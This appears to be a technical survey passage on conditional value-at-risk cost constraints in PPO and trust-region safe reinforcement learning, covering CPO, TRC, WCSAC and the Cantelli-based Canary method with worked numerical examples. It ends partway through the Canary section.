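# CVaR cost constraints in PPO and trust-region reinforcement learning

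## The constraint and the update rules it is added to

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second score, the cost, for events the designer wants to keep rare, such as a robot entering a hazard zone or a trading strategy triggering a margin call. The agent must then earn as much reward as it can while keeping some measure of cost under a limit.

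Most constrained reinforcement learning algorithms limit the average cost per episode, where an episode is one run of the task from start to finish. A conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) constraint instead limits the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. Since about 2020, researchers have added CVaR constraints to two kinds of deep reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust-region methods. Both are on-policy, meaning that they improve the agent's behaviour using data from its current behaviour, then discard the data and collect more. Each batch contains few bad episodes, and the CVaR-constrained algorithms differ mainly in how they compensate for this.

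### Limits on the mean

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). As Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set it out, a CMDP consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and one or more cost functions with a limit d for each. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. One episode under the policy produces a cost at each step, and the cost return is their discounted sum:

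C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later costs. Setting it to 1 gives the undiscounted total cost for an episode that ends. C is random because both the policy and the environment are random. J(π) denotes the mean reward return, and J_C(π) denotes the mean of C. The standard problem is to maximize J(π) subject to the expected-cost constraint J_C(π) ≤ d.

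Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, give the standard objection to limiting expected cost. Suppose two policies have cost returns that follow bell curves with the same mean but different widths, and the task fails above some high cost. The policy with the wider curve fails more often, but a limit on the mean cannot distinguish the two.

For example, policy A might incur a cost of 20 in every episode, while policy B incurs a cost of 500 in 4 per cent of episodes and none in the rest. Both average 20, so both satisfy an expected-cost limit of 25. If a cost of 500 represents a wrecked robot, policy B wrecks one about every 25 episodes while staying within the limit.

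### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Two numbers describe the bad end of the cost distribution. Fix a tail fraction ε, such as 0.05. The value-at-risk (VaR) is the lowest cost level that C exceeds with probability at most ε. The CVaR is the mean of C over the worst fraction ε of episodes. For the two policies, with ε = 0.05 and d = 25:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 20 | 20 |
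| VaR | 20 | 0 |
| CVaR | 20 | 400 |
| Probability that C exceeds 25 | 0 | 0.04 |

Policy B's CVaR is the average over its worst 5 per cent of episodes. These are the 4 per cent at 500 and another 1 per cent at 0, so the CVaR is 400. Its VaR is 0, lower than policy A's, because all the episodes at 500 fall within the 5 per cent that VaR excludes.

For a continuous distribution, CVaR is the mean of C given that C is at or above its VaR. This formula fails when the VaR itself has positive probability and the outcomes at or above it make up more than the intended share of the distribution. Oliveira (2026), in *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*, uses a loss that is 0 with probability 0.80, 10 with probability 0.15 and 50 with probability 0.05. At ε = 0.10, the VaR is 10. The mean of all outcomes of 10 or more is 20, but those outcomes make up 20 per cent of the distribution,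 and CVaR should average only the worst 10 per cent. That consists of the 5 per cent at 50 and a third of the 15 per cent at 10, so the exact CVaR is (0.05 × 50 + 0.05 × 10)/0.10 = 30.

This matters in practice because a batch of training episodes is itself a discrete distribution. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, show that the correct calculation may average a fractional number of scenarios. With 30 episodes and ε = 0.05, the tail is the worst episode plus half of the second worst.

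Papers also define the risk level differently. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) and *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) use a confidence level α, so 0.95 means the worst 5 per cent. Kim and Oh use the same letter for the tail fraction, so 0.05 means the worst 5 per cent. Chow and colleagues also describe CVaR in words as the average of the worst α-fraction of losses, which contradicts their formula; the formula is right. If α is the confidence level, the tail fraction is ε = 1 − α. Confusing the two is a serious mistake, because someone who enters 0.05 into code that expects a confidence level gets the average over the worst 95 per cent of episodes. For policy B, that average is about 21, which is well under a limit of 25.

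### What a CVaR limit guarantees

If CVaR ≤ d, then the violation probability, the chance that C exceeds d, is at most ε. CVaR averages costs at or above VaR, so VaR ≤ CVaR ≤ d, and VaR ≤ d implies this bound by the definition of VaR. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) therefore describes the CVaR limit as a safe approximation of a VaR limit.

The converse fails, as policy B shows. Its violation probability is 0.04, inside an allowance of 0.05, but its CVaR is sixteen times the limit. The stricter CVaR condition limits how large violations are as well as how often they occur. If costs cannot be negative and a policy has CVaR ≤ 25 at ε = 0.05, at most 0.25 per cent of its episodes can cost 500, because a larger share would by itself push the tail average above 25.

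Whether that is useful depends on the task. If every episode above the limit is equally bad, it is more natural to limit the probability of violation, and a CVaR limit excludes acceptable policies. CVaR also depends on the tail of the distribution, which is the hardest part to measure. Sarykalin and colleagues generally favour CVaR for its mathematical properties, but they acknowledge that VaR estimates are statistically more stable and that CVaR can perform poorly on new data when the model of the tail is wrong.

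### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Computing CVaR from its definition means finding the VaR first, and VaR is awkward to optimize: it can jump, and it can have many local minima. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, a paper on financial portfolios, found a way round:

CVaR = min over η of { η + E[(C − η)⁺] / ε }

Here (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and η is an extra number, the threshold variable.

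Raising η slightly raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by that amount times P(C > η)/ε, because only episodes costing more than η have an excess to reduce. The total therefore falls while more than a fraction ε of episodes cost more than η, and rises once fewer do. The minimum is at the crossover, which is the VaR. There, the second term is the average excess of the tail over the VaR, so adding the VaR gives the tail mean, which is the CVaR. For Oliveira's distribution, the expression equals 40 at η = 0, falls to 30 at η = 10, then rises to 35 at η = 20 and 50 at η = 50. The minimum of 30 is the exact CVaR, obtained without splitting the lump by hand.

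An optimizer can therefore search over the policy and η together without computing the VaR at each step. Every η gives a value at or above the true CVaR, so a policy that satisfies the limit at any η also satisfies the CVaR limit. This guarantee holds for the exact expectation, but a training algorithm has only a sample average. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's portfolio theory, the problem is convex when the loss is convex in the decision, so every local minimum is global. That result does not carry over to neural network policies, because their cost is not in general convex in the network's parameters, although the expression stays convex in η for any policy.

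### Policy gradients, advantages and PPO

The policy π is a neural network with parameters θ. A policy-gradient method estimates the direction in which J increases fastest and moves θ in that direction. The usual estimate multiplies the gradient of log π(a|s) by an estimate of the advantage A(s,a) and averages the product over all sampled time steps. The advantage is the expected return after taking action a in state s, minus the expected return from s when the policy chooses the action. The update therefore makes actions more likely if their estimated advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

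Nobody knows the true advantage, so the algorithm trains a second network, V(s), to predict the return from each state. The one-step surprise is then u_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where r_t is the reward at step t. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine the surprises from step t onward:

Â_t = u_t + (γκ)u_{t+1} + (γκ)²u_{t+2} + …

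κ ranges from 0 to 1. (Most papers call it λ, which also denotes the Lagrange multiplier.) At κ = 1, the estimate uses the rewards that actually followed, which makes it noisy but keeps errors in V from biasing the gradient. At κ = 0, it relies on V after a single step, which makes it much less noisy but biased wherever V is wrong. Intermediate values trade noise against bias. The same method, applied to costs with a cost critic in place of V, gives cost advantages, which show how each action changes the mean cost.

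A plain policy gradient justifies only one step per batch. PPO squeezes several passes out of the same data. Let ρ be the probability of a sampled action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximize the average of

min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − w, 1 + w) Â )

where clip holds ρ between 1 − w and 1 + w. Their suggested width is w = 0.2. (They call it ε, one more collision with the tail fraction.) Suppose  = 1. Once ρ passes 1.2 the expression stays at 1.2, so there is nothing to gain by making the action likelier still. Now suppose  = −1 and ρ has drifted up to 1.5. The minimum picks −1.5, the unclipped value, and the gradient still pushes the probability back down. The objective drops changes in ρ that would flatter the new policy and keeps the ones that count against it.

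The clip improves performance considerably. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured a score of 0.82 with w = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clip or penalty, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

### Trust regions and the CPO subproblem

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an approximation to a trust-region constraint that avoids the constraint's heavy second-order computation. The clip only removes the incentive to move far from the old policy, whereas a trust-region method sets an explicit limit. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced the version that most later work builds on. This method maximizes a surrogate, an estimate of the new policy's performance from the old policy's data, while keeping the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence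 between the two policies below a small number δ. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The limit is needed because the surrogate uses the states that the old policy visited, and a very different policy would visit others.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), from Achiam and colleagues, adds the cost limit to this problem. At each update, starting from the current policy π_k, it looks for the policy π that solves:

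- maximize the expected reward advantage of π's actions in the states that π_k visited,
- subject to J_C(π_k) + (expected cost advantage of π's actions in those states)/(1 − γ) ≤ d,
- and average KL divergence from π_k ≤ δ.

Even an exact solution can exceed the true limit, because the second line uses a surrogate. Achiam and colleagues prove that the excess is at most √(2δ)·γ·m/(1 − γ)², where m is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. This bound is loose, since the factor multiplying m is about 1,400 when γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. It shows that small steps limit the excess, but gives little assurance that the excess is small.

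In practice, CPO uses linear approximations of the reward and cost surrogates around the current parameters and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. The resulting problem is small and can be solved quickly. A line search then shortens the step until the sample estimates satisfy the constraints.

Sometimes no step inside the trust region satisfies the limit. Let b be the gradient of the cost surrogate and H the matrix in the quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. The most that one step can reduce the approximate cost is √(2δ·bᵀH⁻¹b), so if the current excess J_C(π_k) − d is larger than that, the problem has no solution. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and moves as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers cost fastest:

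θ_new = θ − √(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b

An algorithm's behavior under a CVaR limit depends a good deal on how often it enters this branch, because it learns nothing about the task while it is there. It can enter the branch by mistake if its estimate of the excess is noisy.

### The Lagrangian and dual ascent

The other common approach turns the constraint into a penalty. For an expected-cost limit the Lagrangian is

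L(θ, λ) = J(θ) − λ(J_C(θ) − d)

where the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets the price of cost in units of reward. A fixed price is hard to choose. In one task with a simulated four-legged robot, Achiam and colleagues found that a coefficient of 1 gave policies with enormous costs, while a coefficient of 5 gave policies that never learned to earn any reward. Dual ascent adjusts the price during training. After each policy update,

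λ ← max(0, λ + β(J_C − d))

with β a learning rate and J_C estimated from the batch. The multiplier rises while the limit is broken and falls while there is slack. This fits PPO with hardly any new code, since the clipped objective can take Â − λÂ_C in place of Â, where Â_C is the cost advantage.

Dual ascent reacts late because it carries λ forward between updates and adjusts it only after costs have changed. CPO recomputes its multipliers at every update. Achiam and colleagues gave a dual-ascent baseline the same trust-region steps as CPO and saw it repeatedly overshoot or undershoot the limit. With the four-legged robot, costs spiked around iteration 350 because the multiplier could not adjust quickly enough as the agent learned to run. CPO stayed close to the limit on the same tasks, though most of those comparisons measured the cost plus a predicted risk of entering unsafe states. Kim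 and Oh cite oscillating multipliers as a reason to prefer trust regions.

Chow and colleagues extended this approach to CVaR, and the deep methods build on their work. They replace J_C with the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression and update three things from each batch of N episodes. The threshold η moves up if more than a fraction ε of the episodes have a cost of at least η, and down if fewer do. The policy parameters follow the ordinary gradient plus a risk term, which weights each episode by λ(C − η)/ε if C ≥ η and by zero otherwise. The multiplier λ moves in proportion to the estimated CVaR expression minus d. The step sizes shrink at different rates so that η settles fastest and λ slowest, which means each policy update uses a nearly correct threshold and a nearly constant multiplier.

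Chow and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal policy, assuming finitely many states and actions, episodes of bounded length, and step sizes that shrink towards zero on a schedule. The proof does not cover deep versions with large networks and constant learning rates. The experiments were also modest, covering an optimal stopping problem and an advertising problem.

A critic can assign mean cost to individual actions because mean cost is a sum of per-step means. The excess (C − η)⁺ can't be split this way, because whether a cost at step 10 matters depends on the costs in the rest of the episode. The actor-critic algorithms of Chow and colleagues therefore add a variable to the state that starts at η and decreases as costs accrue, and they apply any excess over η as a cost at the end of the episode. With this variable in the state, the problem is again an ordinary Markov decision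 process.

### One tail episode in twenty

None of this fixes the shortage of tail episodes. At ε = 0.05, a batch of 20 episodes contains one tail episode on average. If the cost distribution is continuous, the probability that the batch contains no episode above the true VaR is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. When the batch contains only one, that episode supplies nearly all of the risk gradient, and its contribution is multiplied by 1/ε = 20.

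About 44 per cent of Policy B's 20-episode batches contain no disaster. The estimated CVaR is then 0, so dual ascent lowers the multiplier even though the policy's true CVaR is 400. In the other 56 per cent, the worst episode costs 500, so the estimated CVaR is 500. The estimates average about 279 rather than 400 because minimizing over η on a sample fits the threshold to that sample and biases the result downward. Larger batches help, but getting 20 tail episodes per update would take 400 episodes, and a smaller ε would require even more. Tangri and Calliess find that the relative variance of CVaR estimates becomes unmanageably large as ε shrinks.

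The published algorithms replace the raw tail average with something steadier, and the replacements fall into a few families:

- Gaussian methods, such as the trust-region algorithm of Kim and Oh, assume that C follows a bell curve and compute CVaR from its mean and variance, which every episode helps to estimate.
- Worst-case bounds, such as the one Tangri and Calliess use for a VaR limit, take the same mean and variance but allow for the least favourable distribution that has them.
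- Extreme-value methods fit a standard tail curve to the highest observed costs and extrapolate from it.
- Distributional cost critics learn the whole distribution of future cost from each state and read the tail off the prediction.
- Threshold-variable methods, such as the PPO variant of Ying and colleagues, train η alongside the policy and carry it from one batch to the next.
- Nested methods change the target, applying CVaR at every step to the current cost plus the risk of what follows, instead of once to the whole episode.

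## Trust-region updates that assume a Gaussian cost return

A Gaussian distribution is determined by its mean and standard deviation. If the cost return C is Gaussian, an algorithm can use these two numbers to compute the average of the worst 5 per cent, even from a batch that contains no tail episodes. TRC, Kim and Oh's algorithm, uses this calculation in a trust-region update. It limits the mean cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation, whereas CPO limits the mean cost alone.

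### The closed form

For a Gaussian C with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

CVaR = μ + k(ε)σ, where k(ε) = φ(Φ⁻¹(ε))/ε

φ is the height of the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and Φ⁻¹(ε) is the point with a fraction ε of that curve to its left. The formula comes from a short integral. On the standard curve, the average of everything beyond a point z is φ(z) divided by the probability of landing beyond z. Choose z so that this probability is ε, and the average is k(ε). Stretching the curve by σ and shifting it by μ gives the CVaR of any other Gaussian.

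The multiplier k is 0 at ε = 1, where CVaR equals the mean. It is 1.65 at ε = 0.125, 2.06 at ε = 0.05 and 2.42 at ε = 0.02, so it grows slowly as the tail fraction shrinks.

The value 1.65 is also the number of standard deviations between a Gaussian's mean and its 95th percentile, so for Gaussian costs a CVaR limit at ε = 0.125 is the same as a VaR limit at 0.05. Kim and Oh recommend choosing ε this way in a follow-up paper, *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2022), so a user who wants 95 per cent of episodes to stay under the limit should set it to about 0.125. For costs that are not Gaussian, a CVaR limit at 0.125 guarantees only that at most 12.5 per cent of episodes exceed the limit.

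Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) brought the Gaussian shortcut to constrained reinforcement learning in *WCSAC*, a year before TRC. WCSAC is off-policy, so it also learns from stored data that earlier policies collected. It trains one network to predict the mean future cost of each action in each state and another to predict the variance. It puts both predictions into the closed form and penalizes the result with a Lagrange multiplier. Yang and colleagues took the Gaussian model and the recursion for the variance from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2020). WCSAC's limit applies to the future cost from every state the agent visits, whereas TRC's applies once, to the cost of the whole episode.

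### Learning the second moment

The variance of C is the mean of C² minus the square of the mean of C. An ordinary cost critic V_C(s) predicts the mean future cost from state s, and squaring that prediction gives the second term. Kim and Oh define a cost-square function S(s) for the first term, the mean of C² over episodes that start in s.

S has a recursion much like an ordinary value function's. Let c be the cost of the first step and C′ the discounted cost from the next state s′ onward. Then C = c + γC′, so

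C² = c² + 2γcC′ + γ²C′²

Taking averages turns C′ into V_C(s′) and C′² into S(s′). The one-step surprise, or temporal-difference error, is therefore

u_t = c_t² + 2γc_tV_C(s_{t+1}) + γ²S(s_{t+1}) − S(s_t)

TRC sums these temporal-difference errors as generalized advantage estimation does, but with γ² in place of γ. The sum estimates the cost-square advantage A_S(s,a), the amount by which action a raises the expected square of the future cost. Because the formula includes V_C, errors in V_C also cause errors in S.

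Using the second moment captures differences between hazard layouts that averaging per-layout predicted variances would miss. The test tasks scatter hazards at random in each episode, so some layouts are more dangerous than others. Averaging C² over all layouts and then subtracting the squared overall mean includes this variation as well as the randomness within each layout. However, nothing forces the two networks' predictions to be consistent, so the predicted second moment can fall below the square of the predicted mean, which implies a negative variance.

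A less obvious problem is that the training loss for S can make S too small. The loss, which Kim and Oh adapt from WCSAC, is (√S − √target)² averaged over samples. It is smallest when S equals the square of the average √target, which is never larger than the average target and can be far smaller. If the target is 10,000 in 2 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest, its average is 200, but the loss is smallest at S = 4. Real targets are computed partly from the network's own predictions, so they vary less and the bias is milder. The bias still lowers the estimated risk, and it is worst for rare, large costs. The off-policy version of TRC uses ordinary squared error, which does not have this problem.

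### Bounding the next policy's CVaR

To choose an update, TRC must predict the CVaR of a new policy π′ from data that the current policy π collected. CPO's surrogate for the mean gives the state at step t the weight γᵗ. The recursion for S contains γ² where the one for V_C contains γ, so the matching weights for the second moment are γ²ᵗ. Kim and Oh call the result the doubly discounted state distribution:

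d₂(s) = (1 − γ²) Σ γ²ᵗ P(s_t = s)

At γ = 0.99 the ordinary weights add up to 100 steps and the doubly discounted ones to about 50, so the second moment depends more heavily on the start of the episode. The two surrogates are:

- J̃_C(π′) = J_C(π) + (expected cost advantage of π′)/(1 − γ)
- J̃_S(π′) = J_S(π) + (expected cost-square advantage of π′, in states drawn from d₂)/(1 − γ²)

J_S is the mean of C² from the start of the episode. Substituting the surrogates J̃_C and J̃_S into the closed form gives the estimated CVaR of the new policy, J̃_C + k(ε)√(J̃_S − J̃_C²).

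Two theorems bound the error. Let D be the largest total variation distance, in any state, between the action probabilities of the two policies. (Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.) Theorem 1 bounds the second moment:

J_S(π′) ≤ J̃_S(π′) + 2mD/(1 − γ²)

The factor m is the sum of two parts:

- γ²/(1 − γ²) times the largest expected cost-square advantage of π′ in any state. This covers the fact that π′ visits different states.
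- 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest value of V_C times the average step cost. This covers the fact that V_C itself changes when the policy changes.

Theorem 2 combines this result with CPO's bound on the mean to show that the CVaR of π′ is at most the estimated CVaR plus another multiple of D. Part of that multiple is the largest expected cost advantage times 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is 19,800 at γ = 0.99. Another part has in its denominator the standard deviation of the cost return under π′, which is unknown before π′ is run. The bound can therefore become very loose for a policy whose cost hardly varies.

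The proof of Theorem 2 begins by setting CVaR equal to the Gaussian formula. Kim and Oh therefore prove a bound on μ + k(ε)σ, assuming finitely many states and exact value functions. This bounds CVaR only if the new policy's cost return is also Gaussian.

### What is lost with the divergence term

An algorithm that kept the whole right-hand side of Theorem 2 below the limit would satisfy the Gaussian constraint after every update, but it would barely change the policy because the coefficient of D is so large. Kim and Oh therefore drop the term with D and instead limit the average KL divergence between the policies to δ, as CPO does. They argue that D is small inside the trust region, but this does not strictly follow, because the KL limit applies to an average over visited states and D is a maximum over all states.

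Dropping the error term removes the guarantee in both CPO and TRC, but the consequence is worse in TRC. CPO's error term is D times the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy, which also shrinks to zero as the new policy approaches the old one, so halving the step cuts the error bound to about a quarter. In TRC, the second part of m does not shrink, so halving the step only halves the error bound. It also halves the intended change in CVaR, so a smaller trust region does not reduce the error bound relative to that change.

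Because C is a sum of costs, an action at step 10 affects C² both through the square of the cost that follows it and through the product of that cost with the cost already accumulated in the episode. The cost-square advantage omits the product because S(s) covers only costs from s onward.

A two-step episode without discounting shows how much this can matter. The first step always costs 10. At the second, the policy chooses with equal probability between an action that costs 0 and one that costs 2. The total has mean 11, second moment 122 and standard deviation 1, so its Gaussian CVaR at ε = 0.125 is 12.65. Now raise the probability of the costlier action to 0.51:

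| | True value | TRC's surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.02 | 11.02 |
| Second moment | 122.44 | 122.04 |
| Standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Gaussian CVaR, ε = 0.125 | 12.67 | 12.30 |

The surrogate uses 0² and 2² where it should use 10² and 12². It estimates the increase in the mean correctly but underestimates the increase in the second moment, so the estimated variance falls. The policy therefore appears safer when it chooses the higher-cost action more often.

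The example is built to make the error large. If a bad episode contains one isolated cost, no cost has accumulated before it, so the missing product is zero. The error matters most when costs build up steadily, which is also when a Gaussian cost return is most plausible. Tangri and Calliess avoid the error in their own two-moment method by including the cost so far in the state.

### The update and the fallback step

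The remaining problem is to maximize the reward surrogate while keeping the estimated CVaR at or below d/(1 − γ) and the average KL divergence at or below δ. (A cost of d at every step, discounted and summed forever, comes to d/(1 − γ).) The square root makes the CVaR constraint awkward, so TRC replaces it with its tangent at the current policy. By the chain rule, the gradient of the estimated CVaR is

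b = ∇J̃_C + (k(ε)/2σ)(∇J̃_S − 2J_C∇J̃_C)

With this b, the problem has the same form as CPO's, so the same solver can be used. The tangent is least reliable when σ is small, because σ is in the denominator and the slope can change quickly.

If no step inside the trust region satisfies the linearized constraint, TRC takes CPO's recovery step with the new b. This step uses an incomplete gradient to reduce a Gaussian estimate of risk, so it may not reduce the true CVaR.

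### A cost of 100 in one episode in fifty

Suppose an episode costs 100 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 14. Even with both numbers known exactly, the closed form gives the wrong CVaR:

| Tail fraction ε | Gaussian CVaR | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 25 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 31 | 40 |
| 0.02 | 36 | 100 |

The formula overestimates this policy's CVaR when ε is above about 0.07 and underestimates it when ε is smaller. It would therefore reject the policy under a limit of 20 at ε = 0.125, where the true CVaR is 16, and accept it under a limit of 35 at ε = 0.05, where the true CVaR is 40. As ε shrinks, the true CVaR grows like 1/ε until the tail contains only disasters, but k(ε) grows so slowly that the Gaussian estimate reaches 100 only when ε is about three in a trillion.

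Whether the Gaussian assumption is safe therefore depends on the tail fraction ε. In this example, the assumption is cautious at TRC's usual setting of 0.125 but becomes lenient if a user lowers ε to 0.02 for more safety.

The formula can also overestimate CVaR because unusually low costs increase the standard deviation. If an episode's cost is 20 with 90 per cent probability and 0 otherwise, the mean is 18 and the standard deviation is 6. The Gaussian CVaR at ε = 0.05 is then about 30, although no episode costs more than 20.

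The formula also doesn't fully solve the shortage of tail episodes. If no episode in a batch has any cost, the batch's mean, standard deviation and Gaussian CVaR are all 0. Learned critics partly offset this because they retain some information from earlier batches. Tangri and Calliess analyse a different constraint built from the same two moments. The relative error of its estimates stays bounded as ε shrinks only if a fair share of episodes has some cost.

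### TRC's experiments

Kim and Oh tested TRC on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot moves to a goal while avoiding eight hazard areas. The simulator places the goal and hazards at random in each episode. They used a point robot, a car and a four-legged robot called doggo. Doggo was hard to train directly, so they first trained a controller to walk towards a given spot, and the safe learner only chose the spots. They set ε = 0.125 and d = 0.025 and trained each method with five random seeds per task.

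The cost in training was a smooth function of the distance to the nearest hazard, which gives an episode some cost even if the robot never enters one. For the results, they counted entries into hazards and divided by episode length. They ran the mean-limited baselines at several cost limits and reported the best. The table gives the mean violation rate, with the reported CVaR in brackets:

| | Point | Car | Doggo |
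|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | 0.003 (0.017) | 0.002 (0.016) | 0.004 (0.019) |
| CPO | 0.020 (0.058) | 0.011 (0.041) | 0.021 (0.056) |
| WCSAC | 0.016 (0.167) | 0.003 (0.067) | 0.001 (0.009) |

TRC was the only one of the three methods below 0.025 on every robot. It also had the highest score on each robot, where the score is total reward divided by one plus the number of violations. Its lead over the second-best method was 55 per cent with the point robot, 21 per cent with the car and 6 per cent with doggo.

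Kim and Oh computed the CVaR figures from the mean and variance of the violation rate, using the same Gaussian formula as TRC, rather than by averaging the worst episodes. The table therefore can't be used to test the Gaussian assumption. The constraint also applied to the discounted smooth cost, not the violation rate.

The violation rates were probably far from Gaussian. For the point robot, the reported mean of 0.003 and CVaR of 0.017 imply a standard deviation of about 0.0085. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation would put roughly a third of episodes below zero, which is impossible for a count. But the Gaussian assumption cannot have caused a large error at this tail fraction. No distribution with these means and standard deviations has a CVaR above about 0.025 to 0.028 at ε = 0.125, so if TRC's policies exceeded 0.025 at all, it was only slightly.

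A second experiment ran policies trained in simulation on a real wheeled robot, the Jackal, without further training. Hitting an obstacle ended the episode, and in training it also added a cost for each remaining step. In ten real episodes TRC hit nothing, while CPO hit an obstacle in four. WCSAC also hit nothing, but its total reward was −0.6 against TRC's 12.5, so it was hardly doing the task. Ten episodes are enough to reveal a policy that crashes 40 per cent of the time, but they show little about the tail of the cost distribution. With no failures in ten, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

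TRC discards its data after each update, while Kim and Oh's off-policy version reuses it. Off-policy TRC reweights stored actions by how likely the new policy is to take them, and it shrinks the trust region as the current policy moves away from the stored data. Using the old data without reweighting led to more violations. In simulated walking and navigation tasks, off-policy TRC scored higher than the earlier methods and had fewer total violations over training. However, its error bound is too optimistic because the proof treats V_C as unchanged by the update, which leaves out the error from past costs that Theorem 1 of the original TRC paper includes.

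### Measured errors

The clearest test of the Gaussian critic comes from its designers, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022). *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* uses two versions of a toy game in which a spy goes on missions, and riskier missions bring more reward and more cost. In one version, every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is a sum of many independent amounts and is approximately Gaussian. In the other, spies who have gathered too little information after five missions must retire, which gives the cost distribution two peaks.

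They trained WCSAC at a range of tail fractions ε and compared the Gaussian critic with one that learns the quantiles of the cost. In the bell-curve game, the Gaussian critic kept the CVaR below the limit but was overly cautious at small ε. In the two-hump game, it met the limit for ε between 0.7 and 1, then exceeded it by more as ε shrank. The quantile critic met the limit throughout. The closed form predicts this pattern, since the multiplier k(ε) on the standard deviation grows as ε shrinks and the shape of the tail matters more.

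Yang and colleagues' Safety Gym results are less clear evidence against the Gaussian critic, because mean costs were also far over the limit. At ε = 0.5 and a limit of 25, policies trained with this critic had a CVaR of 38 and a mean cost of 37 on a point-robot task, and a CVaR of 63 and a mean cost of 59 on a harder car task. A version that constrained only the mean, and so didn't use the Gaussian tail, did no better, with means of 40 and 65. They found that the multiplier settled at a small value in these runs, apparently because the critic's estimates were below the limit. The critic was underestimating the mean cost, which a better tail formula would not have fixed. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, by Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), later combined trust-region updates with a learned target distribution for estimating risk constraints.

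A policy trained with a Gaussian critic can also meet its limit when the costs are clearly not Gaussian. Yang and colleagues (2021) trained WCSAC on a simple navigation task with ε = 0.1 and a limit of 15. Over 300 test episodes, the cost averaged 14.3 in the worst tenth and 1.4 overall, so nearly all of the cost came from the worst tenth. The 14.3 is a CVaR computed by averaging the worst episodes directly, unlike the CVaRs in TRC's table.

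Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, got mixed results from WCSAC on simulated walking and running robots. The average cost of the ten costliest of 100 test episodes stayed within the limit of 25 on HalfCheetah and Ant but exceeded it on Walker2d and Hopper. In their navigation experiments, on a task where the robot must push a box, the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost about ten times the overall mean for two algorithms. Ten is the highest ratio possible when costs cannot be negative, so almost all the cost fell in the worst tenth.

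The largest measured error is in the probability of exceeding the cost limit. Tangri and Calliess calculated this probability for policies trained with their own method, using a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation as the policies' cost returns. On a simulated four-legged robot with a battery budget, the limit was about 6 standard deviations above the mean, and the Gaussian probability was around one in a billion. The policies actually exceeded the limit in about 0.2 per cent of episodes, roughly two million times as often. On a navigation task, the limit was 5 standard deviations above the mean, and the Gaussian probability was too low by a factor of about 30,000.

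These factors do not apply to CVaR. In the example where one episode in fifty costs 100, the Gaussian chance of exceeding 86, which is 6 standard deviations above the mean, is about one in a billion. The true chance is 0.02, about twenty million times higher. Yet the Gaussian CVaR at ε = 0.02 is too low by a factor of less than three. The Gaussian approximation is therefore much less inaccurate for the average of the worst few per cent of costs than for the probability of exceeding a distant limit.

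## Worst-case and extreme-value estimates of the cost tail

Two later algorithms keep the trust-region update but don't assume that costs follow a bell curve. Canary still uses the mean and standard deviation of the cost, but assumes the worst-case distribution with those values. Extreme Value Policy Optimization (EVO) fits a curve to the highest observed costs.

Tangri and Calliess (2026) introduced VaR-CPO in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*. In their revised paper, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, they renamed it Canary and changed how it recovers from violations.

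### Cantelli's inequality as a cost limit

Canary's stated goal is a VaR limit: at most a fraction ε of episodes may cost more than d. It gets there through Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance that a random quantity lands far above its mean. For any t > 0,

P(C ≥ μ + t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²)

Set t = d − μ, the gap between the mean and the limit. If the right-hand side is at most ε, so is the violation probability. Rearranging gives Canary's constraint:

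(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)², with μ ≤ d

The condition on the mean is needed because squaring removes the sign of d − μ. A policy with a cost of exactly 200 in every episode has zero variance, so it satisfies the first inequality even when the limit is 25. Worse, once the mean is above the limit, raising it further makes the first inequality easier to satisfy.

Taking square roots turns the two conditions into one:

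μ + σ√((1 − ε)/ε) ≤ d

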